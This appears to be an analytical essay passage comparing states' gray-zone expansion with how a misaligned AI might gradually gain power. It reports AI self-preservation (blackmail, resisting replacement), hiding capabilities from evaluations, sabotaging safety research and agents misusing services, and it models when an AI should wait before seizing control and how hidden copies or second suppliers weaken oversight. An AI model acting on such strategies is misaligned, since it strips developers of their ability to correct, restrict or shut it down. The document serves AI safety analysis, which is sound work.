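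*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) fits a mathematical model to countries' behavior over many disputes and links the size of audience costs to press freedom and the rules for removing a leader. It finds that larger costs deter opponents from starting disputes. Autocrats who answer to a party or a junta may face such costs too, so regimes differ in degree.

Salami tactics depend less on threats than open crises do, because a fait accompli involves no demand. An expander still benefits if people believe that it will strike back if they reverse a step, which raises r in Maass's game, and that it will take nothing more, which lowers xR. A misaligned AI might find it hard to convince people of either. If its power is growing, it also has a commitment problem, since it cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. But people who don't yet know they are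 in a contest won't ask for promises, so the lack of audience costs would hurt an AI mainly after people discover the contest, when it might want to bargain.

### Allies, proxies and money

Allies can restrain a state, as the United States restrained Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956. They can also give a leader an excuse to retreat. According to Snyder and Borghard, leaders who back down may claim to be respecting others' opinions, and Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, could say this when he deferred to President Eisenhower. In a democracy, parties and agencies may have to agree before the government acts, which can delay its response. Murauskaite and colleagues note that many gray-zone methods exploit this delay, so the need for agreement weakens defending states as well as expanding ones. An autocracy can skip much of the domestic bargaining but must still consider any foreign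 partners it needs, whereas an AI acting alone would need nobody's consent.

States that work through proxies also have trouble controlling them. Sakstrup and Tolstrup argue in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene?* (2020) that a government's political institutions affect whether and how it supports the warring sides in another country's civil war. An autocracy may be able to arm a militia with less scrutiny, but the militia may still disobey. Altman and Lee found that even a state's own officers may seize land to advance their careers.

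Loose control over a proxy lets a state say that the proxy acted on its own. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested the effect of such deniability in survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy. When an attack was deniable, the cadets were more likely to favor escalation but preferred milder forms of it. An expander that relies on deniability may therefore provoke more frequent but less damaging responses.

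An AI could use copies of itself where a state uses proxies, and copies have no careers to advance. But the AI is also a proxy, because its developer can say that it disobeyed instructions, much as a state disowns a militia. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research in which people blamed a sponsoring state less when it had used a proxy, but wanted equally forceful retaliation against the proxy. If people reacted to AI in the same way, the excuse would spare the developer some of the blame without softening the response to the AI.

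Small steps also cost money. China has to keep ships at Scarborough Shoal, and Russia paid much of South Ossetia's budget. But states do not seem to choose gray-zone methods because they are short of money. Murauskaite and colleagues found that the stronger side in a crisis was more likely to use these methods and the weaker side more likely to use violence, and they infer that norms influence the choice more than resources do. Autocrats can often spend without much scrutiny, but their budgets are still limited. An AI would mostly use other people's computing time and money, so it would bear little of the expense of each step, but those people could cut off its supply.

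### Legitimacy and outside threats

Legitimacy only weakly restrains gray-zone expansion. In *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025), Maass explains that international law deters aggression mainly through the threat of military retaliation in self-defense and, more recently, of prosecuting leaders at the International Criminal Court. Both depend on treating an act as war or something close to it. Maass proposes deterring gray-zone acts in advance by defining "gray zone aggression" in law, criminalizing its methods, and helping countries identify culprits and enforce the law across borders. China's rejection of the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea shows how little an unfavorable ruling can do without enforcement.

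No court could prosecute an AI either, but an AI would lack the legal protections states have. A state has recognized sovereignty, so other governments need a justification to send troops into it or overthrow its leaders. A treaty can also make a state's gains lawful, as happened when the United States acquired Florida. A developer needs no such justification to close an account its AI opened, and no treaty would recognize the AI's claim to keep it.

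The threat of retaliation from other states restrains a state regardless of its domestic politics. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues argue in *The Shadow of Deterrence* (2024) that gray-zone conflict can be a sign that deterrence is working, because the challenger may be holding back for fear of escalation. An AI with no domestic politics would still face this limit, and the limit would be more severe if people could shut down every copy of the AI.

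### What a developer can do to its own system

One state can bomb, sanction or isolate another, but it cannot rewrite the other government's goals. Developers do something close to that when they retrain a model. They may fail to remove an unwanted goal, but they don't have to defeat the model or win its agreement before they try.

Developers can also copy an AI system and rerun an event under different conditions. Anthropic could do this with its own security incidents, whereas no one can rerun February 2014 to see whether Russia would still have taken Crimea if NATO had reacted differently. Developers can repeat such tests thousands of times, which makes it much harder for a misaligned AI to hide how it responds to pressure, although a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

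An AI is also much easier to restrict than a state. A company can remove a permission or stop a run within minutes if it knows about the problem and is willing to accept the disruption. It can easily waste this advantage by not acting. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in which agents were misusing an internal service, but chose not to.

### Coordination among copies and rivals

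Copying could also help an AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AIs able to copy themselves could far outnumber people. A government that wanted a million loyal officials would have to recruit them, train them and watch for disloyalty, whereas copies of one model start with the same abilities and probably similar tendencies.

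Copies of an AI with similar tendencies may not coordinate. Two copies working on separate tasks may compete for the same computing time, and copies without shared memory have no information about what the others have done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated extensively, but their message board also left evidence for investigators. A copy that did not communicate with the others would be harder to notice but could not contribute much to a joint campaign.

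Systems from different developers have less in common and more reason to distrust one another. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this problem in a fictional scenario. A misaligned American system, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, which then allies with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese system. Each would like to cooperate until it can seize power alone and then betray the other. To prevent betrayal, they merge hundreds of thousands of copies into one organization in which neither can succeed without the other.

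Later in the story, the two systems make a deal with a rival loyal to its American developers. Needing each other no longer ensures that they cooperate, because either side might suddenly become strong enough to win. At first they enforce the deal by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, and eventually they design a new AI to enforce it. The scenario is one writer's guess, so it cannot show that AIs would find such solutions, but it makes clear that agreements between AIs could be hard to enforce and that people might notice the enforcement.

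AI Futures Project also suggests that an aligned AI would be slower than a misaligned one in a contest because it would ask people for permission before important actions. In this it resembles a democracy that must win agreement before it acts. But an aligned AI could gain people's support and the computing power they control.

### How much dependence on people protects them

An AI that needs human workers, chips and power stations has a reason to keep people cooperating. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to work out how much this protects people, and mainly whether they could remain better off than before AI if the AI did not care about them at all.

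In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The model requires only that each side can affect what the other gets, not that they negotiate openly, so it can also describe an AI that never announces its aims.

| Symbol | Meaning in Mohseni's model |
|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that people receive |
| x_h | Share people need to be as well off as before AI |
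| κ | What the AI can produce per unit of resources with human help |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of that productivity the AI keeps without human help |
| γ | Cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output |

If people cooperate and receive a share x, the AI produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, the AI has all the resources but works at only a fraction θ of its full productivity, and people inflict damage worth γκ. It is left with κ(θ − γ). The AI prefers an agreement when

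κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ), which simplifies to x < 1 − θ + γ.

People need a share larger than x_h to be better off than before. An agreement can give them that only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is people's leverage, which consists of what the AI would lose without human help (1 − θ) and what people could make it lose by fighting back (γ). The formula applies when γ is no larger than θ. People must also receive at least the share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning, or the AI gets no benefit from them.

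Capability, κ, cancels out, so a more capable AI does not automatically leave people with less leverage. Capability still affects leverage indirectly. If people can destroy 10 units of output, γ is 0.1 for an AI that could produce 100 units but only 0.01 for one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni also assumes that independence will rise with capability, for example as robots take over chipmaking, but the model does not prove this.

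### A worked case

Suppose that the AI gives no weight to human welfare, and that people's welfare from a share x is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, s is 1 and people have everything, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 3, a value Mohseni uses for illustration, people reach the same welfare when 3x = 1, so x_h is one third. Suppose also that a 5 percent share is enough to keep human workers and institutions functioning.

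| Independence θ | Cost people can impose γ | Leverage 1 − θ + γ | More than one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Barely |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.26 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |

Between the second and third rows, the AI becomes ten times as productive, while the amount people can destroy stays the same. The AI depends on people just as much as before, but they no longer have enough leverage. In the last row, the AI needs no help, and people could keep their old standard of living only if they were able to destroy more than a third of its output.

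Enough leverage makes a good agreement possible but does not ensure one. In the first row, suppose people would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer or act faster, would offer them just enough that they gain nothing by refusing. That is a welfare of about 0.32, which requires only 13 percent of the resources. People would accept, even though they would be half as well off as before AI and the AI would still depend on them for half its productivity.

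Mohseni also traces an illustrative path, not a forecast, on which an AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. On that path, people fall below their old standard of living when the AI could keep only about a third of its productivity without them. Leverage alone would have allowed a good agreement until it could keep two thirds. This gap is relevant to salami tactics because an AI could improve its position by making a failure to agree worse for people, without becoming more independent. For example, a company gives an AI this kind of advantage when it lets its skilled staff go.

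The model has an important exception when an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, and could keep their standard of living even without leverage. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want the same land and energy as people, and could outbid them without going to war. The danger in the model therefore depends on both what the AI wants and how much it needs people.

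### Who holds the leverage

In the model so far, humanity is a single party. In practice, an AI depends on particular suppliers, and each supplier cares mainly about whether the AI can switch to another.

Suppose two regions can each supply all the electricity an AI needs. The AI would pay up to 10, and each region would be left with 2 if it made no deal. If one asks for 6, the other can ask for 5 and win the contract, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is 2. Neither region gains anything from the AI's complete dependence on human electricity. If they acted together, they could ask for almost 10. Mohseni proves more generally that when several identical groups can supply an input, each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. A group has leverage when it controls a chokepoint, meaning something the AI needs and cannot get from anyone else.

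The people at the chokepoint may use their leverage for themselves. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, the 5 percent of the population that controls what the AI needs stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI places no weight on human welfare. Everyone else already needs the AI to place a heavy weight on human welfare at an independence of 0.5. The gap comes from the assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority had the same bargaining power and potential losses as the small group, it would not need the AI to place any weight on human welfare at 0.5.

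Finding a second supplier could be a very effective step for an AI pursuing small gains. Signing a contract with another cloud company looks like ordinary prudence, and the AI still needs people as much as before, but the first company can no longer stop it by refusing service.

Competition can work in people's favor too. If several AIs want the same human help, they bid against one another, and people's share rises toward 1 − θ. The share cannot exceed that limit, so the benefit disappears as the AIs become independent of human help. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, which would leave people with one buyer instead of the several they thought they had.

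The political limits mostly slow a state down or make its steps harder to take, while several of the limits specific to an AI could end its campaign.

| Limit | Effect on states | Effect on an AI | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and leadership change | Voters or elites can remove a leader | No election, but a newer model may replace it | AI freer politically, but easier to replace |
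| Audience costs | Retreat costs more, and threats may be more credible | Retreat is free, but threats and promises are harder to believe | Mixed |
| Coalitions and allies | Partners can delay or block a step | A system acting alone needs no consent | AI freer, unless it needs other AIs |
| Control of agents | Proxies and officers have aims of their own | Copies have similar tendencies but may not share memory or tasks | AI probably freer |
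| Budgets | The state must pay for ships, troops and subsidies | Steps are cheap, but others control the resources | Mixed |
| Legitimacy and sovereignty | Law restrains gray-zone acts weakly and protects the state | No court can prosecute it, and no sovereignty protects it | AI more limited |
| Retaliation from outside | Fear of escalation keeps steps small | The response could remove every copy | AI more limited |
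| Control by a developer | No equivalent | The developer can retrain, copy, restrict or shut it down | AI much more limited |
| Dependence on others | Most states have their own workers and territory | It needs human labor, chips and power | AI more limited while θ is low and people control a chokepoint |

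## Whether an AI could afford to be patient

Salami tactics are slow, so they suit an actor that can wait. Some writers expect a misaligned AI to be extremely patient because software doesn't age. But its developer may retrain or replace it within months, long before a slow campaign could succeed.

### The case for waiting decades

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced AI with hostile aims might spend years or decades making itself useful. It would be functionally immortal, so delay would matter little. People would bring it into power grids, finance, health care and supply chains for convenience, and it would gradually gain influence over policy and resource allocation. By the time it openly sought control, people would depend on it too heavily to offer more than negligible resistance. Yampolskiy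 still considers a sudden takeover plausible, but thinks discussion of it has neglected the advantages of waiting.

In Maass's game, people lose more by retaliating as their dependence grows, so this part of the argument is plausible. It is less clear that the AI that waited would benefit. A hospital that cannot manage without AI can often still switch models, and when its supplier releases a new model, that model takes over the work. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had a new flagship by October. A retired model can be stored indefinitely, but it gains no trust or access while nobody runs it.

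Yampolskiy points out that researchers often treat patience as a mark of intelligence. Intelligence helps a system carry out a long plan, but its goals determine whether it wants one. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines a model that wants gold coins only over the next six months but could not escape human control for at least a year. However clever it is, it gains nothing by waiting. Companies may train AI systems to plan far ahead, but as Carlsmith notes, wanting the most profit within a year is different from wanting the most profit over all time. He finds the arguments for expecting goals with no time limit fairly weak, but adds that an AI might have reason to wait even without such goals if progress were fast enough to bring an opportunity soon.

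### Caring about the future and surviving to see it

Patience can mean how much an actor values the future or how long it can expect to last. A discount rate measures how much less a result is worth to the actor for each year of delay. A hazard rate measures the chance per unit of time that something removes, replaces or changes the actor before it can act.

An AI with a discount rate of zero could still be in a hurry. If it cares about the distant future as much as about tomorrow, but its developer plans to delete it on Friday, it has a strong reason to act before then. Yampolskiy's argument relies on both a low discount rate and a low hazard rate, but the absence of aging doesn't guarantee either.

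Several events add to an AI's hazard rate. Further training may change its goal by accident, since developers have no reason to preserve a goal they don't know about. The company may retire it for a better model or run out of money. Another misaligned AI may gain control first. Some of these losses would be partial, because a slightly altered goal might still lead to much of what the original AI wanted.

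Some evidence suggests that the prospect of replacement can push a model into drastic action. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes simulations by Lynch and colleagues in which an AI agent discovered that its company planned to replace it with a system that had different goals, or to change the company's own direction. In many cases the agent acted against the company, sometimes by blackmail. In one scenario, which the researchers considered highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room that was losing oxygen, and the agent often chose not to report the emergency. But these simulations presented an immediate threat and an obvious way to stop it, so they don't show how a model would weigh a small yearly risk of replacement against gains several years away.

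### When waiting pays

Suppose an AI can make one attempt to gain control, and that failure would be the end of it. P(t) is the chance that an attempt at time t would succeed, h is the hazard rate, ρ is the discount rate and W is the value of winning. Seen from today, an attempt planned for time t is worth

W × P(t) × e^(−(h + ρ)t).

P(t) rises if the AI's position improves, while the last factor shrinks as time passes. Waiting a little longer pays as long as the growth rate of the chance of success exceeds the hazard rate plus the discount rate:

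P′(t)/P(t) > h + ρ.

This condition doesn't depend on W, the value of winning. A larger W makes an attempt more tempting but doesn't change the best time to make it.

An AI with a 50 percent chance of being replaced each year gains by waiting a year only if its chance of success would more than double in that time, even if it doesn't discount the future. If its chance is 5 percent now and would be 9 percent next year, waiting gives it only 4.5 percent, because half the time it would be replaced first, so it does better to act now. If its chance would be 12 percent next year, waiting gives it 6 percent, which is better than acting now. If it also discounts the future by 10 percent a year, its chance would have to grow by a factor of more than 2.2.

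The chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how long such growth can continue. The table gives the longest wait that could be better than acting immediately, assuming no discounting and certain success at the end of the wait.

| Yearly chance of replacement | Yearly growth needed in the chance of success | Longest worthwhile wait from a 1% chance | Longest worthwhile wait from a 10% chance |
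|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 1.05 times | 90 years | 45 years |
| 20% | More than 1.25 times | 21 years | 10 years |
| 50% | More than 2 times | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 90% | More than 10 times | 2 years | 1 year |

If an AI starts with a 1 percent chance of success, waiting thirty years could be worthwhile only if the yearly risk of waiting stayed below about 14 percent. Yampolskiy's scenario therefore requires a system, or at least a goal, that lasts much longer than today's commercial models.

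An AI deciding whether to wait also has to look further ahead than the next year. Suppose it has even odds of being replaced each year, and its chance of success if it acts rises from 5 percent now to 6 percent after one year and 40 percent after two. Allowing for the risk of replacement, its overall chance is 5 percent if it acts now, 3 percent if it waits one year and 10 percent if it waits two. Waiting two years is the best of these choices, even though waiting one year is worse than acting now.

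Fast progress in AI may not help an AI that waits. Developers usually put improvements into a new model, so an older one can raise its chance of success mainly by collecting access, money and trust. If it cannot do that quickly, an early attempt is the better choice even when the odds are poor. The weakest systems may therefore have the most reason to move early, if they move at all, and their failures could warn people about stronger ones. Some systems may also move early because they misjudge their chances.

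The rule applies to a single attempt that risks everything. Salami tactics let an AI make small gains while it waits, and a small step can also change the hazard rate. If a hidden copy lowered the yearly risk from 50 to 20 percent, the longest worthwhile wait for an AI with a 1 percent chance of succeeding now would rise from under seven years to about 21. An AI in a hurry might therefore try to secure its survival before it sought money or influence.

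But taking such steps is also risky, because even a small chance of a forceful response at each step adds up over a long campaign. An AI might be safer doing nothing suspicious, but then its position would improve only as fast as people chose to trust it.

### A model that predicts "now or never"

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares two policies for an AI that people might shut down. The AI can comply indefinitely, or it can immediately seize control and remove the risk of shutdown. The symbols r and p have different meanings here than in Maass's game.

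| Symbol | Meaning in Saklakov's model |
|---|---|
| r | Reward the AI receives for each time step in which it operates |
| γ | Discount factor: the value of a reward one step from now, as a fraction of its value today |
| p | Chance per step that people shut the AI down |
| C | One-time cost to the AI of seizing control |

A compliant AI receives r now, and each later reward is worth less because of both discounting and the risk of shutdown. The total is

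r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

An AI that seizes control pays C and gives up one step's reward, but then receives r in every later step without risk:

γr/(1 − γ) − C.

Suppose an AI receives reward r per step, discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step, and loses C if it confronts people. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, compliance is worth 50.25r and confrontation is worth 99r − C. Confrontation is better when C is below about 48.7r, so this AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 percent risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up only about 3.7r. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, it would not confront people even if C were zero, because it cares too little about the future it would secure.

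It matters to keep discounting and survival apart because seizing control can protect an AI from being shut down by people but cannot make it care more about the future. Suppose a second AI is less patient than the one in the main example, with γ = 0.9801, but faces no risk of shutdown. Both value compliance at 50.25r, because the first AI's discount factor and survival probability multiply to the same number (0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801). Seizing control is worth 99r − C to the first AI but only 49.25r − C to the second, so the second has no reason to try.

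Saklakov assumes that confronting people always succeeds and that the AI's losses from doing so never change. Under these assumptions, the AI gains nothing by waiting, so its best policy is to confront people immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if an AI could improve its chances or reduce its losses over time, as it would try to do under a gradual strategy.

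With a small change to the model, delaying the attempt becomes better than both attempting immediately and complying permanently. Suppose C is zero, a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and its chance of success rises from 30 percent now to 90 percent after 50 steps. An immediate attempt is worth 0.3 × 99r, or 29.7r, and permanent compliance is still worth 50.25r. Complying for 50 steps and then making the attempt is worth about 64.5r, even though the AI has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting that long.

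Partial gains also have value in this model. If a small step cut the risk of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, compliance would be worth about 66.9r instead of 50.25r. The largest loss at which confrontation would still be better than compliance would then fall from about 48.7r to 32.1r. An AI that had made itself hard to shut down would have less reason to seize control openly, and might stop before taking full control. That would be somewhat reassuring, but people would have lost much of their ability to correct the AI.

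Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, and both sides know this, people who expect an attack will shut it down first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. This conclusion depends on people knowing what the AI wants and can do, and Mohseni shows why they might not. In Mohseni's model, if people will halt any AI that proves too capable, an AI hides its ability when the loss from hiding itself is less than (1 − η)V, where V is the value it places on continuing and η is the chance that an evaluation exposes the concealment. If continuing is worth 50 and the chance of exposure is 20 percent, it would hide whenever that loss was below 40. This applies to both aligned and misaligned systems in the model, so discovering that an AI had understated its abilities would not show that it was waiting to take control.

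### Leaving the work to a successor

A short-lived AI could still benefit from a long campaign if a later system completed it. The idea of an AI that behaves well until it is safe to do otherwise goes back at least to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which called this deceptive alignment. Such a system cooperates during training so that nobody changes its goal, and it expects the threat of modification to end eventually. Once the threat ends, it switches to pursuing its own goal, which the paper calls "defection". If the threat lasts for the system's whole lifetime, the plan depends on a later system pursuing the same goal.

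Carlsmith considers three generations of a model, released a year apart, in which only the third can escape. The first cooperates in training and keeps its goal, but this helps it only if the third has a similar goal. The first could try to influence how its developer trains the second, but it would have to know how, find opportunities and avoid detection. The second would then have to do the same for the third.

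Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines the same problem for AIs that hide their aims but are too weak to take over. It considers three ways a successor might serve an earlier model's goals.

- The successor might happen to have similar goals. This would not help a model that cared about its own survival, and developers could make it less likely by changing the training data between generations.
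- The successor might reward the earlier model for its help. But the two cannot negotiate in advance, because the successor does not exist yet.
- The earlier model might shape the successor's goals. Its developer had failed to do this reliably with the earlier model, and the model would have to succeed in secret and with less feedback.

These are serious obstacles, though the first seems weaker than the others, because a company often uses similar methods and data from one generation to the next. If the AI had even odds of being replaced each year, and a replacement had even a 60 percent chance of sharing its goal, the yearly chance of losing the goal would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. The AI would then need its chance of success to grow by a quarter each year instead of doubling. The goal would be less likely to survive several replacements. If each had a 60 percent chance of preserving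 it, the chance of it surviving three would be only about one in five.

Redwood Research's fictional example is close to salami tactics across generations. A misaligned model, CoCo-Q, knows it cannot take over, so it mostly does what people ask but occasionally sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. It never attempts a takeover, but a later misaligned model, CoCo-R, does much better because safety research has fallen behind. CoCo-Q's sabotage helps CoCo-R whether or not they share the same goals. OpenAI's agents benefited similarly from the keys and code that another model's agents had left behind.

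### Settling for less than control

An AI with poor prospects might also try to get what it wants without taking over. It could offer useful work in return for resources, seek legal rights, or persuade people that its aims deserve support. Its published arguments might continue to influence people after its developer deleted it. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues more generally that an AI can lose more than it gains from a violent takeover, because the alternative is working within a system of compromise rather than having nothing.

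The appeal of such a compromise depends on how much the AI wants. Carlsmith contrasts a model that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants at least one. The first might choose a tiny chance of controlling the galaxy over a dozen paperclips now. The second could make its paperclip today and would gain little from further power. Carlsmith also compares AIs to people, most of whom would benefit from a billion dollars but never try to start a billion-dollar company, because trying is costly and usually fails.

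Redwood Research proposes offering early misaligned AIs a deal. A company would donate money to a foundation representing the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report security flaws. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Such a deal is easier to make with a weak AI than with a strong one. If the AI values each additional share of resources equally, it should prefer an offered share x to an attempt at takeover when

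(chance that people keep the promise) × x > (chance that a takeover succeeds).

If there is a 60 percent chance that people will keep their promise, an AI with a 1 percent chance of taking over should accept any offer worth more than 1.7 percent of what it could win by taking over. An AI with a 30 percent chance would want more than half. Many AIs might accept less, because they would care more about getting some resources than about getting them all.

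The foundation also makes the AI's short life less of a problem, because it could spend the money on the AI's goals after the company had retired the model. But the AI would have to care about results that might come years later. A low discount rate, which makes Yampolskiy's AI so threatening, would therefore make this kind of bargain easier.

Redwood Research considers the difficulty of making credible promises the main obstacle to deals between people and AIs. AIs cannot enforce contracts in court, and companies sometimes lie to them in tests. An AI that admitted its misalignment would give people valuable information before receiving anything in return. People would have a similar problem, since the AI might break its word once it was stronger. A deal therefore works best if people can immediately verify what they receive, such as a description of a security flaw.

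### Patient and impatient states

States can also face a choice between acting now and waiting. Edelstein's *Over the horizon* examines how established powers dealt with late nineteenth-century Germany, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. It finds more cooperation between rising and declining powers than standard theories predict. Leaders tend to put off dealing with distant threats because they hope to benefit from cooperation in the meantime and don't know how dangerous the rising power will be.

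Takshashila's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* explains Edelstein's point that rising and established powers often have opposite time horizons. A rising power gains by waiting, as China did when it followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its capabilities and bide its time. The established power concentrates on immediate benefits such as trade. A company that earns money from an AI this year has a similar reason to put off asking where its growing reliance on that AI will lead.

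Edelstein's theory is hard to test, however. The Modern War Institute's review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, objects that the book offers no way to measure leaders' time horizons. In Georgetown College's 2018 interview, *Summer Reading*, Edelstein left open whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to its leader. The same question arises with AI, where a goal may outlast the model that has it.

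Delay can also help an actor get better terms. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, ran a bargaining experiment in which offers followed one another quickly, but each round without agreement delayed the payments by a week or a month. They found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power. In the standard model on which they built, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the side that makes the first offer receives

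(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂),

where d₁ is the weight that side gives to a payment one round later and d₂ is the other side's weight. With d₁ = 0.99 and d₂ = 0.9, the first side gets about 92 percent. If it also had even odds of replacement before each new round, its effective weight would fall to about 0.5 and its share to about 18 percent. An AI that cared deeply about the future could thus be a weak bargainer if people knew they could easily replace it.

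*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) explains when differences in patience can lead to war. A rising state can reassure a declining one by giving up some of its strength. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, the United States limited a fleet that had been growing fast enough to alarm Britain. In Chadefaux's first model, states that can bargain over their power in this way never fight.

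That result can fail when what states value also makes them stronger, as territory does. The rising state must then give up something it wants now, expecting to gain more later. Fearon found that peace was still possible if both sides discounted the future equally. Chadefaux shows that peace can break down if they discount it differently, and that the most dangerous combination is an impatient rising state and a patient declining one.

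Suppose the rising side must give up 4 today to gain 6 tomorrow. If it gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9, the later gain is worth 5.4 and it accepts. If the weight is 0.5, the gain is worth only 3 and it refuses. An AI with even odds of being replaced before tomorrow would also use a weight of 0.5, even if it did not otherwise discount the future. It would have little reason to accept limits on its access in return for trust that only a later model would enjoy.

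People's patience matters too. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* quotes Streich and Levy's observation that a declining actor has more reason to fight now the more it values the future. People who worried about the next century would therefore have more reason to restrict a rising AI early than a company concerned with this year's revenue. In many repeated games, by contrast, caring about the future helps sustain cooperation.

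Chadefaux cautions that discount rates are hard to observe, so it is hard to tell which states are patient. An AI developer may not know how much a system values the future, but it largely decides how long each model will last. Frequent replacement leaves less time for a long campaign, if goals don't pass easily to successors. It also gives a misaligned model less reason to accept a compromise and more reason to gamble early.

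## Whether small gains compound, level off or decay

An AI that waits improves its position only if it keeps most of what it gains along the way. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows what this depends on. Let A be the advantage an expander holds. In each period the expander takes a new slice g, loses a fraction d of what it already held (decay), and uses its holdings to gain a further fraction k (reinvestment):

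next period's A = (1 − d + k)A + g.

With g = 1, d = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the expander loses a net 20 percent of its holdings each period and gains a new slice of 1. Its holdings grow until they reach g/(d − k) = 5, where each new slice only replaces what the expander loses. If k is 0.35 instead, holdings grow by 5 percent a period even before the new slice is added, so they increase without limit.

| Reinvestment k (with d = 0.3, g = 1) | After 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 | Limit |
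|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | None |
| 0.35 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 33.1 | 209 | None |

Larger slices raise the limit but cannot remove it, so the main question is whether k exceeds d. This is hard to tell early on. After five periods, the second and fourth rows differ by only one slice, although one campaign is approaching a limit of 20 and the other will grow indefinitely. A campaign with a limit can still be harmful, because 20 might be enough to take control.

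### Do intrusions into networks add up?

Cyber strategists have argued about k and d for years without using those symbols. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed cyber persistence theory, the reasoning behind the American doctrine of persistent engagement. They argue that computer networks keep states in constant contact and that a state with the initiative can make gains without war. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they write that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have for years been "exploiting vulnerabilities for cumulative gain while eroding U.S. power". *How strategy must align* (2023), a presentation of the theory, adds that this environment rewards whoever can best anticipate which vulnerabilities others will exploit.

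The theory's basic unit is the cyber fait accompli. Fischerkeller defined it in War on the Rocks as a limited gain at a target's expense that the side making it keeps because the target relents instead of escalating. His example is China's theft of personnel data from the US Office of Personnel Management. He left the word "quick" out of his definition because an intruder can also gain by staying in a network and copying data over a long period.

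Data theft supports the theory because closing the intruder's access does not bring the data back. The data loses value only as people change jobs or addresses. Access, by contrast, may last for years if nobody notices it and then be lost in an afternoon.

Critics therefore put more weight on secrecy. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law and policy, disputes the claim that interconnection forces states to persist. It argues that states choose to exploit their connections to one another, that they must do so secretly to succeed, and that persistence is only one consequence of this need for secrecy. In the model, an intruder that persists without hiding its activity may raise d faster than it raises g.

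In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) explains how secrecy limits what intruders can achieve. Improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Speed is how soon after its start the operation produces effects. Intensity depends on how badly it affects each target and how many targets it affects. Control covers both the system the intruder has entered and the effects produced through it. An intruder in a hurry has less time to learn how a system works, for instance, and malware that spreads widely may hit targets its makers did not intend. NotPetya, which attackers released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, also crippled companies far outside Ukraine.

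Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including attempts at election interference, sabotage and economic disruption. He used interviews with experts in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and emails, and forensic reports to assess each operation's speed, intensity and control, and then its contribution to Russia's goals. Russia was a leading cyber power facing a much weaker opponent over many years, so cyber operations had a better chance of being useful there than almost anywhere else, but he found that they had only limited utility. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he uses this result to argue against the idea that states can "get more for less" by staying in the gray zone.

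The study is good evidence that disruption seldom shifts the balance of power, but it excludes operations that only collect information, which produce the kind of gain Fischerkeller's example describes. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different things. Healey (2022) also objected that the conclusion that cyber operations have limited utility ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trilemma applies in any strategic context, and that cyber operations become less effective as an actor's goals become more important and urgent.

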